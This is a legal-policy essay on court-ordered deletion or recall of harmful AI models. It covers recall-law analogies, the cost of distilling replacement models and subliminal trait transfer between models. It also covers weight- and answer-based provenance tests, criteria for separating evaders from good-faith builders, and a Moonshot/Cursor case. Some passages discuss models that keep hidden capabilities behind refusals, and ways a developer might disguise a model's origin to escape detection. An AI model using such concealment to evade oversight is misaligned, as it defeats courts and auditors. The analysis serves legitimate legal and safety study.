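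A right to recover costs from the developer is worth little if the developer has no money. Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017, but drivers could still get repairs because the carmakers owed them a separate duty. Under section 30120A of title 49, a carmaker that reorganizes in bankruptcy keeps its recall duties. The same title counts anyone who imports cars for resale as a manufacturer, so even when a car is made abroad, the driver usually has a company that an American court can reach.

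There may be no such company for a downloaded model, because A can take the weights from a foreign developer's website without an importer. If the law treated A as the importer, A would again have to pay for everyone downstream.

The remaining possibility is public money, and American law offers two models. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered landowners to cut down ornamental cedar trees that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards. The owners had done nothing wrong. They received $100 for the cost of removing the trees and could keep the wood, but got nothing for the value of the standing trees. The Supreme Court upheld this as constitutional. Farmers who have to destroy poultry because of bird flu receive more compensation, since the federal government generally pays them the birds' fair market value.

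Under the poultry rule, farmers are more likely to report an outbreak because they expect to be paid. A court may not know that A has a copy of a dangerous model, and A would have good reason to keep quiet if reporting it could only cost A money. But paying A the full $2 million value of its software would be too generous, since A can rebuild the product on another model. It would make more sense for the government to pay A's switching costs and then recover what it can from the developer.

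Many people don't respond to a recall even when the repair is free. Consumers normally have no duty to return a recalled product, although the law forbids them to resell it. In April 2024, nine years after the large Takata recalls began, about 12 percent of some 67 million recalled airbags, or roughly 8 million, were still on the road. If people holding model weights responded at a similar rate, many copies would remain despite the court's order, and those could be copied again.

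### One model, several uses

The main objection to use-based deletion is that a harmful use does not make the whole model harmful. NHTSA recalled cars with inflators that it could link to the failures, and did not recall other cars just because the same company had made them. Lee applies this limit from recall law to her example of the email summarizer that shares a language model with a biased hiring tool. The summarizer doesn't discriminate against anyone, so it falls outside what she calls the pattern of failure.

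An ordinary injunction may work better than an order to delete a model. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused iTutorGroup of using hiring software that automatically rejected applicants over a certain age. The settlement dealt with age discrimination and did not single out the software. Lee points out that this kind of order also applies if a company goes back to rejecting older applicants by hand, which deleting the software would not prevent.

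This objection seems right for the hiring tool, because bias in hiring hurts people only when someone uses the model to choose between job applicants, so stopping that use stops the harm. It fails for the poison gas. The summarizer company's copy of the weights can also provide the instructions for making the gas, so the copy is dangerous even if no customer has ever asked for them, just as a faulty inflator is dangerous in a car that has never crashed.

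In a Jotwell review of Lee's article, Margot Kaminski quotes Lee as accepting that deletion might be justified if the offense is egregious or "the magnitude of the potential harm great", though Lee thinks this will often not be the case.

The reply is weaker if the summarizer runs on the company's own servers and customers see only summaries of their emails, because they may then have no way to obtain the instructions. The remaining danger is that someone will steal or publish the weights, and an order to secure them may be enough. The reply is also weaker for B's student model, which may not have learned the chemistry at all. Fine-tuning or distillation can preserve a capability or lose it, so a court would need to have the particular copy tested before taking it from an innocent holder.

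The comparison with airbags is also imperfect because an inflator can burst without anyone intending it, whereas a poison gas attack needs an attacker. Recall law does cover some misuse. A treatise Lee quotes includes failures caused by "owner abuse" if the abuse is reasonably foreseeable. But there are limits. Lee notes that a ballpoint pen dropped from a tall building could injure someone, yet nobody would recall pens for that reason. A model that repeats what is in any chemistry textbook is more like the pen, while one that guides an untrained person through the steps where earlier attackers failed is much closer to the inflator.

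### What "dangerous" could mean to a court

No US statute defines which AI models are dangerous enough to withdraw, so a plaintiff or regulator would have to use a test written for something else.

| Existing test | What somebody must show | Difficulty with a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfairness under the FTC Act | A business practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh | Merely keeping the weights may not be a business practice that injures consumers |
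| Imminent hazard under the Consumer Product Safety Act | A consumer product presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe injury | Weights may not be a consumer product, and A's clinic software almost certainly isn't |
| Public nuisance | Someone unreasonably interferes with a right common to the public | The plaintiff must connect the holder, not just the developer, with the danger |
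| Contraband | A legislature has made possession illegal | No federal law appears to do this for weights |

The first three tests all involve some judgment about whether a risk is unreasonable, so a court has to consider more than how bad the worst outcome would be. Suppose an attack would do $1 billion of damage, A would use its present model for another three years, and switching would cost $150,000. If p is the yearly chance that A's copy leads to an attack, the expected damage is greater than the cost of switching when:

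p × 3 × $1 billion > $150,000

The chance would have to be more than about 1 in 20,000 a year. The actual chance might be far lower for a company that keeps its weights secure and higher for one that gives them to anyone who asks. Nobody can estimate p with much precision, and a court may reasonably refuse to treat mass deaths as a sum of money. But the calculation shows why the holder's security matters even if its good faith does not. It also assumes that withdrawing A's copy would remove the risk, but withdrawal would achieve little if an attacker could download the same weights elsewhere.

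Before ordering holders to destroy a dangerous model, a court should ask whether anyone can repair it in a way that survives the kind of testing described in the previous section. A product recall can likewise be anything from a warning or small repair to a complete withdrawal with refunds. Peloton withdrew its Tread+ treadmill in 2021 after a child's death and more than 70 other incidents, and resumed sales about two years later, after the regulator had approved a rear guard.

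Several large AI developers publish policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards for a model that reaches one. It would be a mistake for a court to treat a crossed threshold as proof that every copy of the model is dangerous. The developer chooses the thresholds and can change them. It may also treat a model as having crossed one as a precaution, because its tests could not rule the capability out. And thresholds are meant for deciding what safeguards a model needs, not whether the risk is still unreasonable once those safeguards are in place.

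A carmaker that decides in good faith that its cars have a safety defect must notify NHTSA and the owners, but only because Congress requires it. No federal statute attaches a similar duty to an AI developer's threshold. If courts imposed one, developers would have a reason to set their thresholds higher or test less thoroughly.

The test results behind the threshold are still good evidence. A plaintiff can generally use the developer's own statements against the developer. Using them against A is harder, because A did not make them and should have a chance to question whoever ran the tests. A model that stays below a threshold is also not necessarily safe, just as the inflator in the Ford Ranger was unsafe despite having passed its tests.

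## How easily a model can be disguised, and how its origin can be shown

A developer can easily escape an order against a named model if it can build a replacement that works about as well, costs much less than the original, and is hard to trace. A broad order helps only if somebody can tell which models it covers.

### What a replacement costs

Fine-tuning and similar methods take orders of magnitude less computing than training a base model, according to *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025). The QLoRA experiment described earlier needed only one graphics processor for a day.

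Two published training runs allow a rough estimate of how much computing distillation takes. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, judging by figures in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). In an experiment in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a student model went through a million passages of 256 tokens four times, or about 1 billion tokens in all. For models of the same size, the computing needed for training rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so a run as short as the student's would take about a two-thousandth of the computing that Llama 2 took, not counting the computing used by the teacher model.

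At that ratio, replacing a model that cost $78 million to train (the estimate for GPT-4) would cost about $39,000. A student model trained on a leading chatbot's outputs would probably need far more examples, but even 50 times as many would raise the cost to only about $2 million.

These low prices assume that the student starts as an already trained model, as it did in Borkar's experiment. Training one from scratch costs much more. Even the repair method from Bruce W. Lee and colleagues described earlier, which reuses part of the old model, would cost $47 million to $62 million at its strongest setting if the original had cost $78 million. The developer's affiliate in the running example would therefore probably take another company's open-weight model and train it on the original model's answers.

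A student model that is cheap to train may still perform poorly. Borkar and colleagues compared their students with models of the same size trained on the same text without a teacher. In the OLMo-2 family, the student closed almost 90 percent of the gap between the model trained without a teacher and the teacher itself, measured by their errors on new text. In the Pythia family, the student closed only about a sixth of the gap. A plaintiff who claims that a student preserves most of the original's value should therefore have to test that claim.

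### What a derivative model keeps

Each way of making a derivative model preserves different things.

| Method | Weights | Capabilities | Memorized text | Behavioral traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Nearly all, slightly altered | Most, including some that no longer show | Often much of it | Most, except those the new training changes |
| Merging | A share from each parent | A mixture that somebody has to test | Possibly some from each parent | A mixture |
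| Distillation | None from the teacher, unless both started from one base model | Mainly those the teacher used in its answers | Little in recent experiments, but some | Those visible in the answers, and sometimes others |

A fine-tuned model can keep an ability that it no longer shows. Bruce W. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this with a small model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean. They trained it further to imitate a model that had never seen Korean, until the two gave almost identical output. They also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the same model. Then they trained all three models on Korean text. The model that had once known Korean recovered it quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen any.

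So firm A's software might refuse every question about poison gas and still have the ability to answer, while a student model that started from unrelated weights could give the same refusals without that ability.

#### Memorized text

Students seem to inherit much less memorized text. Borkar and colleagues trained a large teacher on a million passages from the web, then gave it the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher did so for 0.33 percent of the passages, an ordinary small model trained on the same passages for 0.17 percent, and a student of the same size for 0.07 percent. The teacher reproduced 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model did not, and the student reproduced only 18 of those.

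The students in this experiment learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. Students that learned from text the teacher generated inherited 2.7 times as many of the passages that only the teacher had memorized. This second result is more worrying for courts, because outsiders who distill a hosted model often get only its text.

These findings don't show that firm B's student is free of memorized training data. Borkar's students were trained on the passages themselves, whereas B's was trained only on its teacher's output. But *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a teacher reproduces its training data, its students are trained on that data too. Borkar and colleagues also cite earlier work on machine translation in which students usually did inherit what their teachers had memorized. And 0.07 percent of a million passages is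 still about 700, when even one may matter to a patient.

#### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the method in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. For example, the researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything other than numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student on the rest. After this training, the student is more likely to name a cat when asked about its favorite animal.

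In Nief's version with wolves, training raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent, at the most favorable setting for the standard instructions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes work finding that much of the signal lies in a few places where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student starting with the same weights, so that learning to make the teacher's choices also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction.

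This seems to depend heavily on a shared base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen families in either direction. An OLMo student of a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats named cats 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the untrained model. If transfer happened between any two models, nobody could clear a student by reading its training data.

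Capabilities can pass the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student with the same base model as its skilled teacher became better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control, which learned from a teacher without the skill.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found much weaker transfer between different models than between copies of the same model. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of the students showed a stronger preference than every control model, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, only 14 percent of students did so, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. The models were small, and the experiment used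 only numbers. The paper cites two other studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between families through ordinary prose, even after filtering.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile result of training with small adapters. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and the wolf figure fell to 12.9 percent when they removed the model's standard instructions. But Tang and colleagues found transfer even when they trained all the weights. For now, a court has good reason to ask whether a student and its teacher share a base model, but it can't safely assume that every student secretly resembles its teacher.

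Student models do not consistently inherit ordinary, visible behavior either. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from reasoning models with standard chat models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced stereotypes 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for the standard models, and were slightly more toxic. The distilled models did better on privacy.

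#### Descent and harm

These experiments support the earlier point that a model's origin alone is a poor guide to the harm it can do. They also suggest where the burden of proof should lie when an order aims to prevent harm. It makes sense to presume that a model with the original weights, such as A's, is still harmful until testing suggests otherwise, but to require some evidence about B's student model itself before taking it away.

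A model's descent matters more if the order aims to stop a developer from keeping its gains, because the affiliate's replacement model can be valuable even if it can't reproduce any record.

### Testing origin with the weights

If a court can get both models' weight files, it can usually find out whether one model contains the other's weights. Zhu and colleagues test this by calculating how likely the similarities between two models would be if the models had started from separate random weights.

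Each layer of a neural network contains thousands of simulated neurons. Their order is arbitrary, so there is no reason for it to match between models trained separately. Fine-tuning changes the neurons slightly but normally leaves them in the same order. If the 17th neuron in one model most resembles the 17th in another, the 18th most resembles the 18th, and so on through the layer, the models almost certainly have a common ancestor.

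The researchers tried the test on 21 models with the same design, which made 210 pairs, and it identified all 69 related pairs. It still recognized a model whose developers had started from the Llama 2 family and trained it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2.

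Avoiding false matches is just as important. Zhu and colleagues trained two models of the same design on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test classified them as unrelated. It should therefore be unlikely to implicate an innocent company just because that company used the same public data as the developer.

A defendant might rearrange a model to hide its origin, so the researchers built a second test that works even if the neurons are reordered or the models have different designs. It can't give exact probabilities, but it reliably separated related from unrelated pairs, even after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also compare parts of models, and the researchers used it to identify which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. This could help with a model assembled from several parents. But the researchers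 chose which disguises to test, and a determined defendant might find one they did not try.

### Testing origin from answers alone

If the suspected model runs on somebody else's server, an investigator may be able to see only its answers. Nikolić and colleagues use the fact that a fine-tuned model tends to continue a text in the same way as its parent. They send both models short prompts with no obvious continuation and compare the first token of each answer. The similarity score is:

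μ = prompts on which both models give the same first token / all prompts

A high score alone is weak evidence, because unrelated models sometimes agree. The researchers therefore also compare the suspected model with control models that are not its ancestors. They conclude that it came from the suspected parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with any control.

The researchers tried the method on more than 600 models, none with more than 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80 to 90 percent of the real family relationships, and 90 to 95 percent of the relationships it reported were real. The second figure would be lower in a collection where derivatives were rarer. In the larger of the two collections tested, 383 of 531 models were derivatives.

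The test's accuracy also depends on the choice of control models. When the researchers used only four, chosen at random, fewer than 10 percent of the accusations in the larger collection were correct. They also warn that two independent medical models may give very similar answers because they do the same job. An investigator who used general-purpose chatbots as the controls for A's clinic software could mistake similarities due to medical training for evidence of a shared origin.

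A newer method checks whether two models make the same mistakes, as a teacher might compare students' exam answers. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, choose 40 multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. They ask the suspected model each question several times, with the options in a different order, and count how often it picks the same wrong answer. In one example, a related model matched the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched it on 10.

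The researchers tested 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of unrelated pairs would be wrongly flagged, Stemma found 87.8 percent of the related pairs. Under the same conditions, the method from Nikolić and colleagues found 19.4 percent, partly because many of the models received their questions in different formats. Stemma also still worked when the researchers changed the suspected model's instructions and settings, as a company offering the model to customers might.

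Neither study tested a company that deliberately changed its model's answers to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues say Stemma should not be the only basis for enforcement.

### What a 1 percent error rate means

A test that wrongly accuses 1 percent of unrelated models sounds reliable enough for a court. But suppose that an enforcer uses it to search a website containing 10,000 models that have nothing to do with the banned one:

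10,000 × 0.01 = 100 models wrongly accused

Suppose the website also contains 50 real derivatives. At Stemma's detection rate, the test would find about 44 of them. It would flag 144 models altogether, and only 31 percent would be real derivatives, so an enforcer who sent a deletion demand for every flagged model would usually be wrong. The test result alone would not be enough in an American civil case, where a plaintiff normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not.

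The same test is much stronger evidence against a company that is already under suspicion. If other evidence made it an even bet that a particular model came from the banned one, a positive result would raise the probability to:

0.878 / (0.878 + 0.01) ≈ 99 percent

So an enforcer needs to tell the court how it found the model. A match found in a search of 10,000 models is much weaker evidence than a match with a model whose maker had downloaded the banned weights the week before.

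Even the 1 percent false-positive rate is uncertain, because it is based on six or seven false matches among the 672 unrelated pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested. If the true rate were 2 percent, the search would wrongly flag 200 models instead of 100.

A second test would help only if it made different mistakes. Two tests that measure how similar the answers are might wrongly flag the same innocent medical model. It would be better to use the answers to choose which models to examine and then compare their weights. If the weights were available for all 144 models on the list, comparing them would probably clear most of the 100 innocent ones.

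### Why distilled students escape

If the affiliate had started its replacement from another company's model, the weights test would find no connection with the developer's model. That result would be correct under Zhu and colleagues' definition, which treats two models with separate random starting weights as independent even if one learned from the other's answers. If the examiner also had the other company's model, the test would identify it as the parent.

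Stemma's high detection rate doesn't solve this problem, because Zhang and colleagues group distilled models with their base models rather than their teachers. For example, they count a Mistral model distilled from a Qwen-based DeepSeek model as a relative of Mistral, and would have recorded a match with Qwen as a false positive. The 87.8 percent figure therefore measures how well the method finds a student's base model, not the teacher that a court would want to identify.

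The way a student model works may also give clues to its teacher. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's approach to programming problems with that of a student trained on records of Claude's work. The student inherited Claude's full range of actions, though it used some more often than Claude did. This similarity might help an investigator who already suspects a particular teacher, but a comparison of one pair of models can't establish an error rate, and other models may have learned to work in the same way.

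An examiner with the student's weights may be able to learn more. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to examine the changes to a student's weights and identify traits it has picked up, without seeing the data that caused those changes. A trait alone doesn't identify the teacher it came from, however, because many teachers could have the same one.

For distilled models, the best evidence is therefore likely to be ordinary records: the student's training files, the prompts its maker sent, the teacher's server logs, and the dates of each. The affiliate would have these records or know who did. B would probably have only an invoice from its vendor. A broad order would by its terms cover both students, but without the records a plaintiff might not be able to prove that either came from the developer's model.

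## Writing an order that separates evaders from good-faith builders

The developer's affiliate and firm B both have students of the same model, and inspecting the two files might not reveal any difference that matters. The companies differ because only the affiliate set out to evade the court. An order could therefore specify which holders must give up a derivative model, as well as which models it covers. But evaders can read the order too, and will try to pass as good-faith builders like B.

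### Dates, knowledge and ties

The simplest rule protects anyone who started building before a certain date. Dates are easy to check if the evidence comes from someone other than the builder, such as a website's download logs or a cloud provider's invoices. Choosing the date is harder. If the cutoff is the final judgment, a developer that expects to lose can keep handing out its model throughout the lawsuit, and every recipient who starts building before the judgment will qualify. If the cutoff is the filing of the complaint, any company can scare customers away from a rival's model by suing, however weak the claim.

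Under a reasonable compromise, a builder would lose protection when it receives a warning detailed enough to check. A builder that gets no warning would lose protection when a judge first rules publicly that the claim is likely to succeed.

Software also changes constantly. If every new version counted as a new start, firm A would lose its protection the first time it fixed a bug. But if no new version did, a company could download the weights early, leave them on a disk, and later turn them into a replacement for the banned model. A court could borrow from patent law's protection for people who have made substantial preparations, described earlier. It could protect the product A was already selling or seriously preparing, including repairs to it, and treat a new product as a new start.

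Knowledge is a fairer test than a date, but it is harder to prove. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), Pentalpha bought one of SEB's deep fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied it. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it had copied SEB's, and he found no infringement. The Supreme Court held that a company is willfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it, and that Pentalpha had done so.

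A builder could try the same trick by paying a consultant to certify a model's origin while withholding the vendor's emails, so a court should ask what the consultant saw before giving the certificate any weight. Claimants can also abuse a knowledge test. A claimant could cheaply turn everyone who had downloaded a model into a knowing user by sending them all a warning letter. A letter should count only if it identifies the model, describes the alleged wrong, and includes enough evidence for the recipient to investigate.

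The third criterion is the builder's ties to the defendant. The affiliate obviously fails this test, so a cleverer developer would use a company it does not own, perhaps one started by former employees. Ownership records would not reveal that connection, so it would be more useful to ask who paid for the computing, chose the teacher model and receives the revenue. A court that treated every commercial tie as suspicious would wrongly suspect most honest customers. The direction of the payments also matters, because A may pay the developer for technical support, as any customer might, but the developer has no ordinary reason to pay A.

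### How much came from the original

The fourth criterion is how much the derivative depends on the original. The FTC's "in whole or in part" wording sets no minimum, but the EU's Trade Secrets Directive does. Under article 2(4), goods are infringing if their design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing "significantly benefits" from a trade secret unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. The directive covers only trade secrets, such as stolen weights or confidential data, but a court could borrow the wording for other cases.

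The European test would let a developer keep its model in the case of the 500-word blog post. But it would not necessarily help the affiliate, because it counts benefits to the production process. One of the directive's recitals mentions secrets that make production cheaper or faster, and distilling a student saves most of the time and money that an independent model would have taken. Under the directive, selling infringing goods is an unlawful use only if the seller knew, or ought to have known, that someone had used the secret unlawfully. That would protect B until it received a credible warning.

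The directive does not say how large a benefit has to be to count as significant. One way to measure it is to compare the product with what the builder could have made lawfully:

contribution = value with the tainted model − value with the best lawful substitute

If A's software is worth $2 million now and would be worth $1.9 million on another base model, the tainted model contributes $100,000, or a twentieth. This measure doesn't require tracing individual documents through training. But a model with many close substitutes will appear to contribute little, even if its developer flagrantly broke the law.

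Merging the model with others, or selling it as part of a much larger product, could also make its contribution look smaller. Courts can limit this by measuring the model's contribution to the function it performs, such as summarizing clinical notes, instead of to the whole product. For the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them, "in whole or in part" is better wording because it sets no percentage they could try to stay below.

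None of this measures harm, which a court has to test for separately.

An evader can probably fake any one of these criteria, but faking several at once is harder. A company set up before the lawsuit passes a test based on dates, but if the developer controls it, the two will have payments and messages to explain. Cutting those ties helps only if the developer also gives up control of the model and the income from it, which is most of what it wanted to keep.

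### Chips inside phones and cars

American trade law has dealt with a similar problem since the 1980s. The International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency, can ban imports that infringe US patents. Sometimes the infringing article is a small part of another product, and the ITC has to decide whether to ban the whole product.

In 1989 the U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC) banned EPROM memory chips that Hyundai made abroad as a contractor for General Instrument, according to the ITC's notice of the order, *Certain Erasable Programmable Read Only Memories*. Hyundai also put such chips into its own products. Morrison Foerster's *ITC Exclusion of Downstream Products* explains that the ITC weighed nine factors and extended the ban to Hyundai's computers, computer peripherals, telecommunications equipment and automotive electronics, but not to its cars. The ITC thought banning the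 cars would be excessive and would do little more for the patent owner.

The factors suit AI models surprisingly well. This table applies them to A's clinic software and the affiliate's replacement model, assuming the replacement has few customers so far.

| EPROMs factor | Firm A | Affiliate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the infringing part compared with the whole product | About a twentieth | Nearly all |
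| Who makes the product | An independent company | A company tied to the developer |
| Extra benefit to the claimant from covering it | Small | Large |
| Extra harm to the defendant | Little, since the loss falls on A | It loses its replacement |
| Burden on third parties | Clinics lose their software | Few customers lose anything |
| Availability of alternatives without the part | Yes, after about four months | Yes |
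| Likelihood that the product contains the part | High, and the weights can confirm it | Depends on training records |
| Opportunity for evasion if the order leaves it out | Low, if A keeps the weights to itself | Very high |
| Whether Customs (here, the court) can enforce the ban | Yes, once A is a party | Yes, if the records survive |

Almost every factor favors sparing A and stopping the affiliate. But the ITC assigned no weights to the factors, so in a closer case two judges could agree on every factor and still reach different results. In a dispute between the lighting company OSRAM and LG, most of the accused light-emitting diodes entered the country inside other products. Duane Morris' *ITC denies full relief based on EPROMs factors* reports that an order that did not cover those products would have been worth little to OSRAM, but the EPROMs factors still weighed against full relief.

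#### *Kyocera*

For almost twenty years, the ITC could also use these factors to ban products made by companies that nobody had accused. The Federal Circuit's *Kyocera Wireless Corp v ITC* (2008) ended that practice. Broadcom had complained to the ITC about Qualcomm's phone chips, in the same dispute as *Broadcom v. Qualcomm*, described earlier. It named only Qualcomm, although it knew that almost all the accused chips entered the country inside other companies' phones, and knew who those companies were.

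In June 2007 the ITC banned the chips and the phones that contained them, except for phones imported before the order. It had heard evidence on remedies from dozens of witnesses and let six outside companies take part on that question alone. Nineteen appellants that Broadcom had not named challenged the ban and won a stay that November, according to Jones Day (2009), the law firm that argued the appeal for ten of them.

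The court set the ban aside. Section 337 of the Tariff Act provides for two kinds of order. A limited exclusion order applies only to people whom the ITC has found to be violating the law, so Broadcom could not use one to block phones from companies it had never named. A general exclusion order applies to everyone's infringing imports, but the ITC may issue one only in two situations:

1. It is necessary to stop people from circumventing a limited order.
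2. There is a pattern of violation, and it is difficult to identify the source of the infringing products.

Broadcom and the ITC argued that hard-to-identify importers would escape if limited orders covered only named companies. The court replied that Congress had dealt with this problem by providing for general orders, which require more proof. Broadcom had apparently made a "strategic decision" to avoid both naming the phone makers and meeting the extra burden of proof.

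Patent owners now have to name the makers of finished products if they want a limited order against them. Morrison Foerster describes two such orders from 2018, against VIZIO televisions and Toshiba computers. In both cases, the ITC decided that the public interest did not require an exception, noting that consumers could buy televisions from many other suppliers and that the Toshiba computers were not essential to health care or public safety. A could make a much better argument for an exception for its clinic software.

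### What carries over to software

*Kyocera* interprets a trade statute, so it does not govern an ordinary court considering a deletion order, but its approach is worth copying. A claimant who knows about A should name A. A claimant who wants an order against unknown holders should first show why a narrower order would fail, with evidence such as the affiliate's work on a replacement. The possibility that somebody will launder a model exists in every case, so it should not be enough.

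The U.S. Customs procedure for redesigned products is also worth copying. In one ruling, Customs considered a request from a representative of the Japanese company Sanyo to import six semiconductor models. The representative argued that Sanyo had redesigned them and that an exclusion order no longer covered them. A builder that has retrained its product on a new base model needs a similar way to get an official answer before it spends money on selling the product.

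Customs can enforce an order against a chip by inspecting shipments of phones, but nobody inspects downloads of model weights. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a company made dental aligners in Texas from digital models that its affiliate had sent over the internet from Pakistan. The Federal Circuit held that the ITC's power over imported "articles" covers only material things, not electronic transmissions. So the ITC could not ban downloads of weights from abroad, even with a general exclusion order, though it might be able to ban imports of a physical device with the weights stored on it.

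Import bans are also easier on people who have already bought the product. The order in *Kyocera* did not cover phones that were already in the country, whereas deletion would take away A's working copy. It is easier to check whether a phone contains a particular chip than whether a model was distilled from another, because a distilled student need not contain any identifiable part of its teacher. A general order against derivative models would therefore lead to many more disputes about what it covers than a general order against chips, and the people with the most to lose would not have taken part in the original case.

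### Giving builders a hearing

*Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008) arose after Greg Herrick, an aircraft enthusiast, sued the Federal Aviation Administration for the plans of a vintage airplane and lost. His friend Brent Taylor then sued for the same documents. The lower courts held that Herrick had in effect represented Taylor, so Taylor could not bring the same claim. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a judgment normally does not bind someone who was not a party, even if another person with the same interest has already made the same arguments.

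The Court listed six exceptions. A nonparty may be bound if it:

- agreed to be bound;
- has a certain legal relationship with a party, such as being the next owner of the same property;
- had a suitable representative in the case, as members of a class action do;
- controlled the earlier lawsuit;
- is acting as a stand-in for a party that lost;
- falls under a special statutory scheme, such as bankruptcy, that lawfully cuts off later claims.

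The affiliate might fit the fourth or fifth exception, but A and B fit none of them. The rule in *Taylor* limits bringing a claim a second time, while Rule 65(d)(2) limits injunctions, but both protect a person's right to be heard before losing something.

Even the affiliate should get a hearing if the claimant knows about it. In *Zenith v. Hazeltine* (1969), a trial court had entered judgment against a company and its parent, although nobody had served the parent or made it a party. The Supreme Court held that the trial court could not treat the two as the same company without giving the parent a chance to contest this.

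A hearing also gives the judge information that the original parties may not have. The developer doesn't know how long A would need to switch, and the claimant has no reason to find out. The six outside companies in the Qualcomm investigation could discuss the remedy but not whether Qualcomm had infringed the patent. It would be fair to bar A in a similar way from contesting how the developer obtained its data, as long as A could still dispute whether its own model is a derivative, whether it does any harm, and what removing it would cost.

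#### Finding them

Builders can't ask for a hearing if they don't know about the case. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed a bank to give notice by newspaper to people whose interests or addresses it could not reasonably discover, but required more than that for people whose addresses it had. For a model, this would mean writing to the developer's known customers and licensees and posting a notice on the pages where people downloaded the weights. B would probably miss both, because it dealt only with its vendor. The court could require anyone who receives the notice to pass it on to their own customers.

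The claimant can join a known builder as a defendant, or the builder can ask to intervene. Rule 24 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a person with an interest in the property at issue intervene if the case could damage that interest and the existing parties do not adequately represent it. Joining 1,000 builders one by one would be impractical, and many would be outside the court's jurisdiction.

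A less burdensome alternative is to set a deadline for claims. After a criminal forfeiture order, for example, federal law gives other people who claim the property 30 days from notice to ask for a hearing. That deadline can bar late claims because Congress set it by statute. Without a similar statute for models, a court could not treat A's silence as consent to deletion.

The court could still give A a good reason to come forward during the window. Because the claimant is a party, the court can make its injunction conditional on the claimant accepting certain terms, such as a promise not to seek deletion from builders who apply in time and qualify. That promise would not protect A from people who never joined the lawsuit, since the judgment would not bind them either.

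### Moonshot, Kimi and Cursor

A real chain of models shows how hard these criteria can be to apply. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models. It attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to one of them, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Anthropic said that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the requests concentrated on skills including coding and the use of software tools. Fortune (2026) reported these claims as allegations the next day.

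A month later Cursor, the coding-tool company, launched its own model, Composer 2. A developer named Fynn intercepted the coding tool's internet traffic and found a model name that began with "kimi-k2p5", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 had started from Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and a cofounder said that not mentioning this at launch had been a mistake.

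If Composer 2 descends from Claude, three things must be true:

| Link | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Moonshot collected Claude's answers on a large scale | Anthropic's account of its own records, which no court has tested |
| Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on those answers | Anthropic alleged that Moonshot wanted to improve its models, but did not say which ones it trained this way |
| Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 | Confirmed by Cursor and Moonshot |

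So the last link is well supported, but the middle one is a guess. Suppose a court thought the first link was 90 percent likely, and the second 60 percent likely if the first was true. The chance that both were true would be 54 percent, barely enough for an American civil case. If the second figure were 50 percent, the chance would drop to 45 percent and the claim would fail.

A later accusation does not fill this gap in the evidence, because it concerns Kimi K3, which came out four months after Composer 2. Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a White House official said Moonshot had used Fable, a newer Anthropic model, to make K3. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's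 summary, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

Suppose a court found the accusation true of K2.5 and ordered Moonshot to delete the model. Would the four criteria protect Cursor?

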